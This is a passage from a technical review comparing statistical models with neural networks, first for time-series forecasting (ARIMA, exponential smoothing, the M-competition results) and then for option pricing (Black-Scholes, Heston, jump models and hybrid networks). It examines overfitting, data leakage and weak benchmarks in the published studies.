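zₜ = c + a·zₜ₋₁ + θ·εₜ₋₁ + εₜ

and has three constants: c, a and θ. Taking changes removes the level, and it turns a straight-line trend into the constant c. To handle a season, the modeller also subtracts the change from twelve months earlier. A popular monthly model does both subtractions and then uses only two constants, one for last month's error and one for the error a year ago.

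Exponential smoothing and ARIMA models overlap. Simple exponential smoothing gives the same forecasts as an ARIMA model with c = 0, no terms for earlier changes and θ = α − 1. Both families assume that the future is a weighted sum of the past, that the level and slope drift gradually, and that the season has a known length. Software usually fits many variants and picks one by an information criterion such as the AIC, which is a measure of misfit plus a penalty for each fitted constant. The standard way of using these models therefore includes regularisation.

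### Scaling the error

Forecasters need an error measure that they can average over products selling ten units a month and products selling ten thousand. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides a model's average miss by that of a naive forecast:

MASE = average of |yₜ − forecast| over the test months ÷ average of |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| over the training months

Here m is the number of observations per year, 12 for monthly data. The denominator is the average error from forecasting each training month with the same month a year earlier. If sales usually differ by 20 units from a year before and the model misses by 12 on average, its MASE is 0.6. A score above 1 isn't always bad, because forecasting 18 months ahead is harder than forecasting from the same month a year earlier. Many studies also report the sMAPE, which expresses each miss as a percentage of the average of the forecast and the actual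 value.

### Networks fitted to one series at a time

*Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) compared eight statistical methods with ten machine-learning methods on 1,045 monthly series from M3, a forecasting competition whose results were published in 2000 and which drew mainly on business and economic data. The series had about 118 observations on average. For each method, a separate model was fitted to all but the last 18 months of each series and then used to forecast those months.

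The standard network had one hidden layer. Cross-validation chose how many recent months it used as inputs, up to five, which in turn set the number of hidden units, up to 11. At its largest, it had 78 weights to learn from roughly a hundred months of data. A Bayesian version started with assumptions about the likely size of the weights, which penalized large ones. Two other networks were recurrent, meaning they carried information from one month to the next. The more elaborate one, a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, had about 200 weights.

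| Method | Misfit on training months (%) | MASE, one month ahead | MASE, average over 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 2.59 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Exponential smoothing, variant chosen automatically | 2.30 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Theta (simple smoothing plus a drift) | 2.36 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Last value, adjusted for season | 3.66 | 0.56 | 1.05 |
| Bayesian network | 2.11 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Standard network | 2.11 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
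| Simple recurrent network | 1.98 | 0.54 | – |
| LSTM | 1.84 | 0.72 | – |

The LSTM fitted the training months best but forecast worst, which is clear overfitting. Makridakis and colleagues gave a likely reason. The AIC limited the complexity of the ARIMA models, but the standard network trained for up to 500 iterations with no rule for stopping early, although some series would have needed only a few iterations and others several hundred. Weak regularisation therefore caused part of the networks' poor forecasts, but we can't tell from this experiment how much.

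The study's abstract overstates the results when it describes the machine-learning methods as dominated on both error measures and at every horizon. On MASE over 18 months, the Bayesian network was 0.01 behind automatic exponential smoothing and ahead of simple smoothing (0.97) and Holt's method (0.94). The gap was clearer on sMAPE, where the Bayesian network scored 12.1% and Theta 10.9%.

Makridakis and colleagues also gave the standard network an advantage by trying ten ways of preparing its data and choosing the one with the lowest error on the held-back months, which is leakage. Without any preparation, the network's one-month MASE was 0.67. Removing the seasonal pattern lowered it to 0.57, since the network's input covers only five months and so leaves out the same month last year. Removing the trend and applying a power transformation as well lowered it to 0.55, but the formulas still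 did better.

Makridakis and colleagues suspected that the series were too short to train networks properly, but they could not test this because all their series had a similar length. The 2018 result is best read as a comparison of well-tuned formulas with small networks trained separately on about a hundred observations with little regularisation.

### Growing the training set

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019), in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, tested the suspicion about length by drawing learning curves for 90 longer series. Each method trained on the first 18 observations of a series and forecast what came next, then repeated this with a growing training set until it had 1,000 observations. At each size, they ranked the methods on each series and averaged the ranks over the 90 series. Ranking stops a few series with extreme errors from deciding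 the result, but it hides the margins, so a method that always comes a close second gets the same average rank as one that always comes a distant second.

Up to 144 observations, the statistical methods had better average ranks, as in the 2018 study. With more observations, the machine-learning methods gained ground and overtook them on forecasts one step ahead. The crossover appears on a plot, but the paper gives no number for it. On forecasts several steps ahead, the two groups only drew level. Many businesses need long-horizon forecasts, so the advantage of machine-learning methods at 1,000 observations was narrower than the headline finding suggests.

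The least-squares arithmetic for a known rule predicts this pattern. However, none of the five machine-learning methods was a neural network. They were random forests, Gaussian processes (which forecast from similar past situations), a rule-based regression, a regression built from straight-line segments, and a linear regression with a penalty. The last is a weighted sum of past values, much like the autoregressive part of ARIMA, so the experiment supports a claim about flexible methods in general somewhat loosely, and it is only indirect evidence about networks. The 2022 journal version reaches the same conclusion in nearly the same words, and the software it cites covers the same five methods and no network.

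### Fitting one model to many series

Neural networks became more competitive when forecasters began training one network on many series instead of fitting a separate network to each. A retailer with a thousand products has a thousand short sales histories, and a single network can learn from all of them. It forecasts each product from that product's own past, using the same weights for every product. If each history covers 100 months, the network has about 100,000 training examples.

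Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, explained why one model shared across many series can work even when the series have little in common. The model forecasts each series from its own history, and ice cream and umbrella sales have different histories. A single function of the whole history can therefore return the same forecasts as models fitted separately to each series, although this does not guarantee that training will find such a function. The shared model also needs a longer memory than separate models, because if it sees only the last few months, it will give the same forecast for two series whose recent months match.

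The second step compares how far each approach can overfit, using a standard bound. If errors run from 0 to 1 and a method chooses among M possible rules on the basis of N independent observations, then with probability 1 − δ

out-of-sample error < training error + √[(ln M + ln(2/δ)) / 2N]

A computer stores each constant in 64 bits, so a model with k constants has at most 2^(64k) possible rules, and ln M is about 44k. Suppose there are 617 series with 100 effective observations each, and δ is 0.05. Separate models with three constants each have 1,851 constants in total, and the square-root term in the bound is 0.82, which guarantees almost nothing. For a single shared model with 25 constants, the term is 0.09. Adding more series does not help the separate models, because each new series adds three constants along with its 100 observations. The shared model could have 1,851 constants before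 its guarantee became as weak as theirs.

These are worst-case bounds, and Montero-Manso and Hyndman treat the comparison between them as a heuristic. The comparison also assumes that the series are independent, which sales of different products in one shop during a recession are not. But their experiments support the same conclusion. On the 617 monthly series of M1, the first of the M competitions, they fitted one linear formula that forecast each month from the previous 25. This formula, with 25 constants, was more accurate than ARIMA and exponential smoothing models fitted to each series, though the ARIMA models had about 1,600 constants in total. They gave the formula no information about seasons, yet its error fell by almost 30% when they extended its input from the previous 12 months to the previous 13.

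They also split the monthly series of M4, a much larger competition dataset, into ten random groups and fitted a linear formula to each. These formulas forecast more accurately than either a single formula for all the series or the separate models. Series in a random group are no more alike than series in the full set, so similarity cannot explain the gain. Ten formulas have ten times as many constants as one, and there were enough data to estimate them.

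When one model is shared across many series, a network's extra capacity can help it catch up with statistical models fitted separately to each series. On the 1,428 monthly series of M3, a shared linear formula stayed well behind the separate models, but a shared five-layer network came close to them. A harder test pooled all 100,000 M4 series, from hourly to yearly, and let the shared models see only the last 12 values. For forecasts one step ahead, separate ARIMA models had a MASE of 0.762, the shared linear formula 0.928 and the shared network 0.815. The network reached 0.760 only after it also received the frequency of each series and some summary features. Across M1, M3, M4 and a tourism dataset, the separate models usually had lower error on the training data but lost more accuracy on new data. This suggests that they were overfitting, even with only a few parameters each, rather than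 lacking flexibility.

### The 2018 comparison, repeated with shared networks

Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, returned to the same 1,045 monthly series and trained each network on all of them together. They used four designs: a feed-forward network, a recurrent network called DeepAR, a Transformer (the design behind language models) and WaveNet, which was originally built to generate audio. They trained 50 copies of each from different random starting weights and took the median forecast.

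| Method | MASE, 18 months | sMAPE, 18 months | sMAPE, month 1 | sMAPE, month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.91 | 11.98 | 8.02 | 16.46 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.90 | 11.17 | 8.24 | 15.63 |
| Median of those two | 0.88 | 10.97 | 7.91 | 15.07 |
| 50 feed-forward networks | 0.91 | 11.51 | 10.35 | 14.08 |
| 50 DeepAR networks | 0.93 | 11.25 | 8.05 | 15.16 |
| All 200 networks | 0.86 | 10.41 | 8.55 | 13.81 |

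No single design clearly beat exponential smoothing, even with 50 copies, but the median of all 200 networks beat the median of the two formulas by 2% on MASE and 5% on sMAPE. Averaging many fits, which reduces estimation variance, seems to have mattered at least as much here as the choice of network.

The networks were less accurate than the statistical models in the first month and more accurate in the last, but flexibility may not be the reason. Software normally chooses a statistical model's constants to minimise the error one month ahead, then applies the model repeatedly to reach month 18. The networks learned to predict all 18 months at once. To test whether this difference mattered, Makridakis and colleagues fitted Holt's method both ways. The version fitted to 18-month errors did worse at first and better later, as the networks had. A formula with four constants can therefore gain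 part of the networks' long-range advantage if it is fitted for that horizon.

The networks also needed far more computing time than the two formulas, which took 78 minutes to fit and run on all the series. The 200 networks took about two weeks, and tuning them took a further 7,289 hours. A forecaster who skips the tuning can expect worse results. Prater, Hanne and Dornberger (2024) found in *Generalized Performance of LSTM in Time-Series Forecasting* that LSTMs with mostly default settings did not beat the median result in Libra, a forecasting benchmark.

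On all 3,003 series of M3, the 200 networks had an sMAPE of 12.27%, against 13.04% for the median of the two formulas. Their advantage was larger on the yearly series (7.3%) than on the monthly ones (5.5%), even though some yearly series have as few as 14 observations. A network that learns from many series is limited much less by the length of any one of them. Pretrained forecasters also learn from series outside the dataset.

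Pooling alone was not enough. Makridakis and colleagues also fitted a shared linear model in the style of Montero-Manso and Hyndman. Its sMAPE over all the series was 16.99%, worse than the 15.46% from repeating the last value with a seasonal adjustment. It did reasonably well on yearly data and very badly on quarterly data. It used only as many past values as it had to forecast, 8 for quarterly series and 18 for monthly ones, which may be too few for a shared model that has to learn seasonality from the data.

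### The M4 and M5 competitions

Competitions remove two of the usual reasons to distrust a comparison, because entrants tune their own methods and cannot see the test data. The M4 competition, held in 2018, had 100,000 series, and its benchmark was the average of three exponential smoothing methods (simple, Holt's and damped). *The M4 Competition* (2018), the organisers' first report, reports that none of the six pure machine-learning entries beat this benchmark, and only one beat a forecast that repeats the last value, adjusted for seasonality.

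The winner was a hybrid. Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, combined exponential smoothing with LSTMs. Each series has its own smoothing constants and seasonal factors, and the smoothing equations estimate its current level. The method divides the recent observations by the level and the seasonal factors, which leaves numbers near 1 for any series, whether it counts ships or loaves. An LSTM whose weights are shared across many series reads these numbers and predicts how the series will move. In simplified form,

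forecast = level × seasonal factor × network output

Gradient descent adjusts the smoothing constants and the network's weights together. The formula models the parts that are specific to each series and can be estimated from a short history, while the network replaces the straight-line trend with one learned from many other series. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far-reaching contributions*, this hybrid was close to 10% more accurate than the benchmark on sMAPE. Twelve of the 17 most accurate entries were combinations of mostly statistical methods. The second-place entry also learned across series, using a machine-learning algorithm to set each statistical method's weight in the average.

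*Forecasting with sktime* (2020), which introduced a forecasting toolbox and used it to replicate parts of M4, found, however, that simple, pure machine-learning methods beat the statistical ones on the hourly series and came close to the winner. Each hourly series has at least 700 observations, so this fits the learning curves of Cerqueira and colleagues, but it again doesn't show how long a series must be before networks in particular start to beat statistical methods.

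The M5 competition, in 2020, used more than five years of daily unit sales at Walmart. The *M5 accuracy competition* paper lists 42,840 series, made up of 30,490 at the most detailed level and the totals built from them. Many of the products are related, and entrants also had prices and calendar events, so shared models had more to learn from than in M4. The best entry was 22.4% more accurate than the best statistical benchmark, according to *M5 Competition Virtual Awards Ceremony* (2020), notes on the event. The improvement was larger for the totals than for individual products.

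The winning entry in the M5 forecasting competition used machine learning, but not a neural network. It used LightGBM, which builds a long sequence of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. LightGBM was also among the tools of the top 50 competitors. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that only 7.5% of the teams beat the best benchmark, an exponential smoothing model chosen automatically, so most teams gained nothing from the added complexity of their methods.

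## Option prices: formulas against networks

Exponential smoothing is based on patterns that forecasters have noticed in data, whereas the standard formulas for option prices are derived from an economic argument. The most famous, the Black-Scholes formula, leaves only one number to estimate, the volatility of the underlying asset. Researchers have been comparing neural networks with it since the early 1990s.

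### A formula with one unknown

A European call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike, on a fixed date. Suppose the strike is 100 and the date is three months away. If the share ends at 112, the owner buys it for 100 and is 12 better off. If it ends at 95, the owner lets the option lapse and gets nothing. The problem is to work out what the option is worth today, when the share costs 100.

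Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton solved this in 1973 by showing how to copy the option. A trader buys part of a share, mostly with borrowed money, and keeps adjusting the holding as the share price moves, so that the position ends up worth exactly as much as the option. The option must then cost the same as the copy, because otherwise anyone could buy the cheaper of the two, sell the dearer and pocket a riskless profit. If the share's volatility σ (the standard deviation of its returns over a year) is constant, the price of the call is

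C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

Here S is the share price, K the strike, T the time left in years, r the interest rate and N(x) the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. N(d₁), called the delta, is the fraction of a share that the copy holds.

Anyone can look up S, K, T and r, so σ is the only unknown. If S and K are both 100, T is three months, r is zero and σ is 20% a year, then σ√T is 0.1, d₁ is 0.05 and d₂ is −0.05. The two probabilities are 0.51994 and 0.48006, and the price is 100 times their difference, or 3.99.

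The calculation also works backwards. Because the price always rises with volatility, a trader who sees the option quoted at 3.99 can find the single value of σ that produces that price. This value, 20% here, is the option's implied volatility. With it, the formula gives the price at every other strike, such as 10.71 for a strike of 90 and 0.95 for a strike of 110, so one example is enough to fit the whole model. A small error in that example changes these prices only slightly. If the quote had been 4.09, the implied volatility would be 20.5% and the formula would price the 110 strike at 1.02. A network trained from scratch on the 3.99 quote alone could match that quote and still give any price for the 110 strike.

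### Where market prices depart from it

Suppose the market prices of the three calls are 11.19, 3.99 and 0.59. These prices imply volatilities of 24% at the 90 strike, 20% at 100 and 17% at 110. Implied volatilities in real markets often slope like this, which is called a skew, or form a U shape, called a smile. No single σ can match all three prices, and a thousand more quotes from the same market would not help. The Black-Scholes formula has almost no estimation variance, but it is misspecified.

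Steven Heston's 1993 model reduces the misspecification by letting volatility change. It has one equation for the share price and one for its variance V, the square of the volatility:

dS = rS·dt + √V·S·dW₁

dV = κ(θ − V)·dt + γ√V·dW₂

These equations describe how to simulate the share price and its variance in small time steps dt. At each step the share price grows at the interest rate and receives a random shock, dW₁, whose size depends on the current variance. The variance drifts back towards a long-run level θ at speed κ and receives its own shock. The correlation ρ between the two shocks is usually negative for shares, so volatility tends to rise when prices fall. This makes large falls more likely than Black-Scholes allows and raises the implied volatility of low strikes. The model has five constants: κ, θ, γ, ρ and today's variance.

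In Heston's model, the share price still moves without sudden gaps. *Pricing options and computing implied volatilities using neural networks* (Liu, Oosterlee and Bohte, 2018) reports that models of this kind recover the skew accurately, especially for options with a medium or long time to run. Jump models add abrupt moves, such as an overnight crash. In the model that Darrell Duffie and co-authors published in 2000, jumps arrive at random and change the share price and its variance together. This adds five constants, which set how often jumps come, how large they are and how the two kinds of jump relate. Each extension can match more shapes of skew, but it has more constants to estimate from the same quotes.

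### Networks that learned the formula from examples

Hutchinson, Lo and Poggio (1994), in *A Nonparametric Approach to Pricing and Hedging Derivative Securities via Learning Networks*, tested whether a network could learn the Black-Scholes formula from prices alone. They simulated two years of daily prices for a $50 share with 20% volatility, created options on it under the Chicago exchange's rules, and priced every option each day with the formula. They generated ten such histories, with about 6,000 option prices in each on average, and trained separate models on each history.

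The standard network had four hidden units and 17 weights. A radial basis function network, which added up four curved surfaces centred on different points, had about 20 weights. Both took two inputs, the time to expiry and the share price divided by the strike, and predicted the option price divided by the strike. Dividing by the strike builds in the theory that doubling both the share price and the strike doubles the option price. The interest rate and volatility were constant in the simulation, so the networks only had to learn a smooth function of two inputs from 6,000 noise-free points.

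On new simulated data, the radial basis network explained 99.95% of the variation in prices on average and the standard network 99.48%. A pair of straight-line formulas, one for options with strikes below the share price and one for the rest, did nearly as well at 99.27%. The standard network's worst result was 76.6%, compared with 94.3% for the straight-line pair.

Hedging was a harder test. Hutchinson and colleagues simulated a trader who sells an option and holds the number of shares given by a model's delta, adjusting once a day until the option expires. With a perfect model and continuous adjustment, the gains and losses would cancel. For a three-month option worth $2.29, with the strike at the share price, the typical error was $0.21 with Black-Scholes, $0.30 with the radial basis network and $0.37 with the standard network. Daily adjustment leaves some error even with the true formula,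 and the radial basis network did better than the formula in 36% of the 500 test histories. For a six-month option with a strike of 40, the typical error was $1.19 with the standard network and $0.09 with the formula. Options so far from the share price were probably rare in the training histories, and Hutchinson and colleagues warn that their networks may perform badly outside the range of the training data.

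The ranking changed with real prices. Hutchinson and colleagues split prices of options on S&P 500 futures from 1987 to 1991 into ten half-years of about 6,200 prices each, then trained the models on one half-year and tested them on the next. On average, the standard network explained 95.5% of the variation in prices and Black-Scholes explained 84.8%. The pair of linear models also explained 95.5%, but it hedged worse than Black-Scholes, while the networks hedged better.

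However, this was a weak version of Black-Scholes. Its volatility came from the past 60 days of returns, which gave values between 10% and 94% in a period that included the crash of October 1987. The networks trained on thousands of option prices. The formula used none, although a single quote is enough to fit it. Hutchinson and colleagues themselves called this benchmark naive. They also thought the network approach needed too much data for thinly traded options, and expected a formula to do better almost always when the behaviour of the share price is well understood.

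### Weak benchmarks and random splits

*Neural networks for option pricing and hedging* (Ruf and Wang, 2020) reviewed about 150 later papers. More than half of the abstracts stress how well the networks did. Most of the papers compared the networks with Black-Scholes, most often using a volatility estimated from past returns, as the 1994 study did.

Ruf and Wang found that the conclusions often depend on the choice of volatility. In a 2006 study they describe, a network beat Black-Scholes when the volatility came from past returns and lost when it came from option prices. In their own work on hedging, a network did no better than a simple two-factor regression once the benchmark also hedged against changes in volatility. Black-Scholes with each option's own implied volatility has zero pricing error by definition, so it is useless as a benchmark for prices.

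The review's other main warning is about leakage. Option data form a time series, but some researchers split them into training and test sets at random. Suppose bad news lifts volatility from 20% to 30% for a single day, and the three-month option in the example jumps from 3.99 to 5.98. A random split puts most of that day's prices in the training set and the rest in the test set. If the inputs include the level of the index, and the index was at that level only on that day, the level identifies the day. A flexible model can then learn the day's volatility from the training prices and apply it to the test prices, which nobody pricing tomorrow's options could do. Black-Scholes with one historical volatility cannot use this information, so the leak favours the network, much as duplicated rows favoured the more flexible method in Sharma's experiment.

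In Ruf and Wang's table, about 20 entries have random splits, and more than 40 others have a question mark in the split column. They recommend splitting by date and using the ratio of share price to strike as an input, because the ratio stays in the same range over the years while the index level does not. Splitting by date can make training data scarce again. Volatility changes over time, so some researchers train only on a recent window and keep moving it forward. A longer window contains more examples, but the older ones come from different market conditions. Ruf and Wang consider the right window length an open question.

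### Hybrids that keep the random shocks

Wang and Hong (2021), in *Option Pricing by Neural Stochastic Differential Equations*, built a hybrid from the Heston model. They kept its two equations and their random shocks but used four small networks for the drift and volatility terms of the price and the variance. The resulting option price has no closed formula, so a computer simulates many paths for the share price, calculates the option's payoff at the end of each, and averages and discounts the payoffs. Training adjusts the networks' weights until these discounted averages match the observed prices.

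The networks in this hybrid take the current price, variance, interest rate and time as inputs, but not the strike. All strikes with the same expiry date therefore share the same simulated paths, and a higher strike can never produce a higher price, whatever the weights are. A plain network has to learn this ordering from examples.

In *Neural Jumps for Option Pricing*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to the jump model. Eight networks set the drift, volatility and jump size of both the price and the variance, along with the jump rate and the correlation between shocks. Jumps are hard to train with gradient descent because they come in whole numbers, so a slightly higher jump rate either changes nothing on a simulated path or adds an entire jump. They replaced the count with a smooth weighted mixture of zero, one, two or more jumps, which responds gradually to the rate.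 They also made the strike an input to the networks. This adds flexibility, but paths can now differ between strikes, so the guarantee about higher strikes no longer holds.

The paper reports two simulated experiments, one with prices from the Heston model and the other from the jump model. The share price started at 100 in both. The training set had only 45 options, covering nine strikes from 60 to 140 and five expiry dates from one month to a year. The test grid had 170 options, covering 17 strikes and ten expiry dates. All 45 training combinations are also on the test grid, and the paper does not mention removing them.

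The third experiment used 591,284 call options on the S&P 500 from 2018 to 2022. Zheng and colleagues trained on the first four years and tested on the last year, which avoids the leakage from random splits. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the pricing error in price units, on the training and test options. The average S&P 500 option in the data cost about 151.

| Model | Heston data: training | Heston data: test | Jump data: training | Jump data: test | S&P 500: training | S&P 500: test |
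|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-Scholes | 0.49 | 0.61 | 1.20 | 1.36 | 5.70 | 6.43 |
| Heston | 0.38 | 0.47 | 1.02 | 1.21 | 4.89 | 4.46 |
| Jump model | – | – | 0.69 | 0.90 | 4.51 | 4.29 |
| Plain network | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.06 | 3.17 | 4.08 |
| Hybrid without jumps | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 3.92 | 2.68 |
| Hybrid with jumps | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 2.93 | 2.47 |

The hybrid with jumps had the lowest test error on the jump data and the S&P 500, and practically tied with the other hybrid on the Heston data. The plain network came last on the Heston data and third from last on the jump data, but beat all three formulas on the S&P 500.

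### Did the plain network lack data?

Zheng and colleagues attribute the plain network's poor result on the Heston data to the small number of training options, 45. This is plausible, and the network's better result on the S&P 500 seems consistent with it. But the experiment doesn't test this explanation, because the number of simulated options never varies and the S&P 500 data differ from the simulated data in much more than size.

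The training errors point to a cause other than a lack of data, which usually leads to overfitting with a low training error, as it did for the LSTM in the 2018 forecasting comparison. Here the plain network had the highest training error of the five models, 0.95, which was more than its test error and about twice that of Black-Scholes. A network of moderate size should be able to reproduce 45 simulated prices almost exactly, so a network that doesn't is probably too small, badly scaled, too heavily penalised or not trained for long enough. The paper does not give the plain network's size or describe its tuning.

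The gap is also uncertain. Zheng and colleagues compared each pair of models with a test of equal accuracy. The p-value was 0.56 for the plain network and Black-Scholes, and 0.06 for the plain network and Heston, meaning that a gap as large as the one with Heston would arise about 6% of the time between two equally accurate models. The network did better than Black-Scholes on mean squared error, which counts large misses more heavily, with 1.05 against 1.37.

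The jump data again had 45 training options, but this time the plain network's test error was lower than Heston's and Black-Scholes's, although only its lead over Black-Scholes was statistically significant. Neither formula accounts for the jumps in these prices. Wang and Hong had earlier used the same grid of 45 training options, with prices from a variant of the Heston model that the standard formula cannot reproduce. In their tests, the gated network from *Gated Neural Networks for Option Pricing* (Yang, Zheng and Hospedales, 2016), whose design guarantees economically reasonable prices, had an error of 0.62, compared with 1.35 for Heston and 1.63 for Black-Scholes. So 45 examples can be enough for a network to beat a formula, if the network's design suits the problem and the formula is wrong enough.

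The Heston formula's test error on the Heston data was 0.47, about twice that of the hybrids, even though a well-fitted Heston model should have almost no error on prices generated by a Heston model. The stated settings may explain this. The simulated share grows by 4% a year, while the interest rate is 2.5%, and the Heston pricing formula, like Black-Scholes, treats the share as if it grew at the interest rate. If the simulated option prices reflect the 4% growth, as the equations in the paper imply, the formula was misspecified after all and would underprice a one-year call with a very low strike by about 1.5. The hybrids learn the drift from the prices, so they could absorb the difference, which may account for part of their lead on this dataset.

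On the S&P 500 options, the plain network had the second-lowest training error, 3.17, but a clearly higher test error, 4.08. This time the pattern does look like overfitting, or like a model fitted too closely to the market of 2018 to 2021 to price the options of 2022. The network's lead over Black-Scholes was statistically significant, but its leads over Heston (p = 0.07) and the jump model (p = 0.24) were not. Both hybrids beat every formula and the plain network with p-values below 0.01. The hybrids had larger errors on long-dated options with strikes far from the index, where Zheng and colleagues suggest that the formulas may be less misspecified.

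The effective sample is also smaller than 591,284, because all the options are on one index and those traded on the same day share the same volatility and news. The data therefore cover 1,258 days of one market. The paper does not report how often the models were refitted, but some refitting seems likely. With the index at 3,500, a change of one percentage point in volatility moves the price of a three-month option with a strike near the index by about 7. Black-Scholes could hardly have kept its average error below 6 with a single volatility for all four training years, which included the market stress of early 2020. A model refitted every day would have had about 470 options to learn from each time.

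Wang and Hong's results on real options show more directly where structure makes up for missing data. For options on an S&P 500 fund, the gated network had a slightly lower test error than their hybrid, 3.4 against 3.7, and Black-Scholes had 5.7. The gated network was better for the middle 80% of strikes, where quotes are plentiful. The hybrid was better in the lowest and highest tenths, and in the lowest its error was 6.5 against the gated network's 9.6. Even a large dataset can have few quotes at the strikes a trader needs to price.

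In *Machine Learning Methods for Pricing Financial Derivatives*, Fan and Sirignano (2024) found the same advantage for hybrids with bigger networks. Their networks had two layers of 200 units, set the drift and volatility, and were trained on about 1,600 S&P 500 contracts a day. They report more accurate prices than Black-Scholes, Heston and a model in which volatility depends on the share price and the date. They evaluated the models on relatively few days because training takes so much computation.

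### A million prices from the formula itself

Data are unlimited when a network only has to imitate a formula. Liu and colleagues drew a million random combinations of share price, time, interest rate and volatility, calculated the Black-Scholes price for each, and trained a network on 90% of them. The network had four layers of 400 units, or about 480,000 weights. Its typical error on the other 10% was 0.009% of the strike, or less than one cent on a strike of $100. A network with eight inputs, trained on about a million Heston prices, was nearly as accurate.

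The networks were meant to speed up pricing, since banks have to calculate thousands of prices each time they fit a model to the market. The speedup was largest for implied volatility, which conventional methods find by repeatedly improving a guess. A trained network calculated it for 20,000 options in 0.2 seconds on a graphics processor, while the fastest conventional method took about 20 seconds.

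Liu and colleagues also varied the size of the training set, from about 3,000 examples to 194,000, for the network that calculates implied volatility. As the set grew, the error kept falling, and so did the variation between runs with different random starts. The form of the input also mattered. When the network received the raw option price, its estimate of implied volatility was off by 1.2 percentage points on average. When Liu and colleagues first subtracted the part of the price that does not depend on volatility and took the logarithm of the rest, the average error fell to 0.01 points. Someone who knows the formula can work out this change of variable in a few lines. The raw price is a poor input for options whose strikes are far from the share price. Their prices barely respond to volatility, so a tiny change in price corresponds to a large change in implied volatility, and networks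 approximate such steep relationships poorly.

A network can also learn a formula from noisy prices. Milyushkov (2025), in *Can Machine Learning Algorithms Outperform Traditional Models for Option Pricing?*, simulated 100,000 Black-Scholes prices and added random noise. The formula, given the true volatility, had a mean squared error of 0.009, nearly all of it from the noise. A simple network with two layers of 50 units was still behind at this sample size, with an error of 0.057, though that was accurate enough for many purposes, since prices ran up to 44.5.

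Liu and colleagues' networks also reproduce the errors of the formula that generated their training data. A network trained on a million Black-Scholes prices would still give 10.71 for the call with a strike of 90, whose market price is 11.19.

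## Option prices: networks with pricing theory built in

A network trained only on formula prices learns the formula's errors, while one trained only on market prices has to learn from examples what theory could have supplied. Zheng and colleagues took a middle approach by keeping the random shocks of a pricing model. Other researchers borrow less from theory. They drop an input, rule out impossible prices, train the network only on the formula's errors, or train it first on simulated prices.

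### Dividing by the strike

Like the networks of Hutchinson and colleagues, this design relies on the theory that doubling both the share price S and the strike K doubles the price of a call, C. The ratio C/K then depends only on S/K and the time left, T. If a call with a strike of 110 costs 0.95 when the share costs 100, a call with a strike of 220 costs 1.90 when the share costs 200. A network that predicts C/K from S/K and T gives this answer without any examples at the higher price level.

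The rate for smooth rules gives a rough estimate of how much the step helps. For a rule of smoothness 2 with d inputs, halving the error takes 2^((4+d)/4) times as many examples, which is 3.4 times with three inputs and 2.8 times with two. Cutting the error to an eighth takes 38 times as many examples with three inputs and 23 times with two.

Garcia and Gençay (1998), in *Pricing and Hedging Derivative Securities with Neural Networks and a Homogeneity Hint*, explain that the homogeneity assumption fails when future returns depend on the current price level. Some models make volatility a function of that level. Suppose a share's volatility is 20% when it costs 100 and 30% when it costs 50. A three-month call with its strike at the share price is worth 3.99 at the higher price and about 2.99 at the lower one. A network whose only price input is the ratio of share price to strike would value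 the second call at 1.99 if it valued the first correctly.

Garcia and Gençay also took the idea a step further. Both of their networks used S/K and T as inputs, so their experiment does not measure the gain from dropping an input. It measures the gain from giving the network the two-part shape of the Black-Scholes formula:

C/K = (S/K)·f₁(S/K, T) − e^(−αT)·f₂(S/K, T)

f₁ and f₂ are small networks that replace the formula's two probabilities, and α is a fitted constant that acts as the interest rate. With 1,612 training examples of simulated Black-Scholes prices, the two-part network's mean squared error was about 20% lower than the plain network's.

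Garcia and Gençay then used real S&P 500 calls, training on the first half of each year, choosing the network's size on the third quarter and testing on the fourth. The two-part network's squared error was 46% of the plain network's in 1987, between 89% and 98% from 1988 to 1992, and 72% in 1993. The gain was largest in 1987, when the October crash made the test quarter least like the training data. In 1993, the gain was largest for short-dated calls with high strikes and long-dated calls with low strikes, and they concluded that the structure helps most where training examples are few.

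A trader's hedge depends on the slope of the price curve, and a network can be close on prices while its slopes are badly wrong. When Garcia and Gençay chose network sizes by pricing error, the plain network's average hedging error in late 1988 was above 30, compared with 3.80 for the two-part network and 4.50 for a linear model. Black-Scholes beat both networks. When they chose the sizes by hedging error instead, the two networks hedged about equally well and both beat Black-Scholes.

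### Ruling out impossible prices

Some sets of prices would let a trader make money without risk. Suppose a network prices calls with strikes of 90, 100 and 110 at 11.19, 6.00 and 0.59. A trader could buy the first and third for 11.78, sell two of the second for 12.00 and keep the 0.22 difference. At expiry, the position pays between 0 and 10. To prevent this, call prices have to be convex in the strike, meaning that the price curve never bends downwards. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Solving Derivative-Constrained PDEs* (2026) lists the other conditions: a call's price can't increase as the strike rises, can't fall by more than the discounted rise in the strike, and can't be lower for a later expiry date. Training an ordinary network on pricing errors does not guarantee any of these conditions.

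Dugas, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Incorporating Functional Knowledge in Neural Networks*, designed a network whose prices satisfy two of these four conditions whatever its weights are: they are convex in the strike, and they don't fall when the expiry date moves further away. In simplified notation, the network computes

C/K = e^(w₀) + Σ e^w · softplus(b + e^v·S/K) · sigmoid(b′ + e^(v′)·T)

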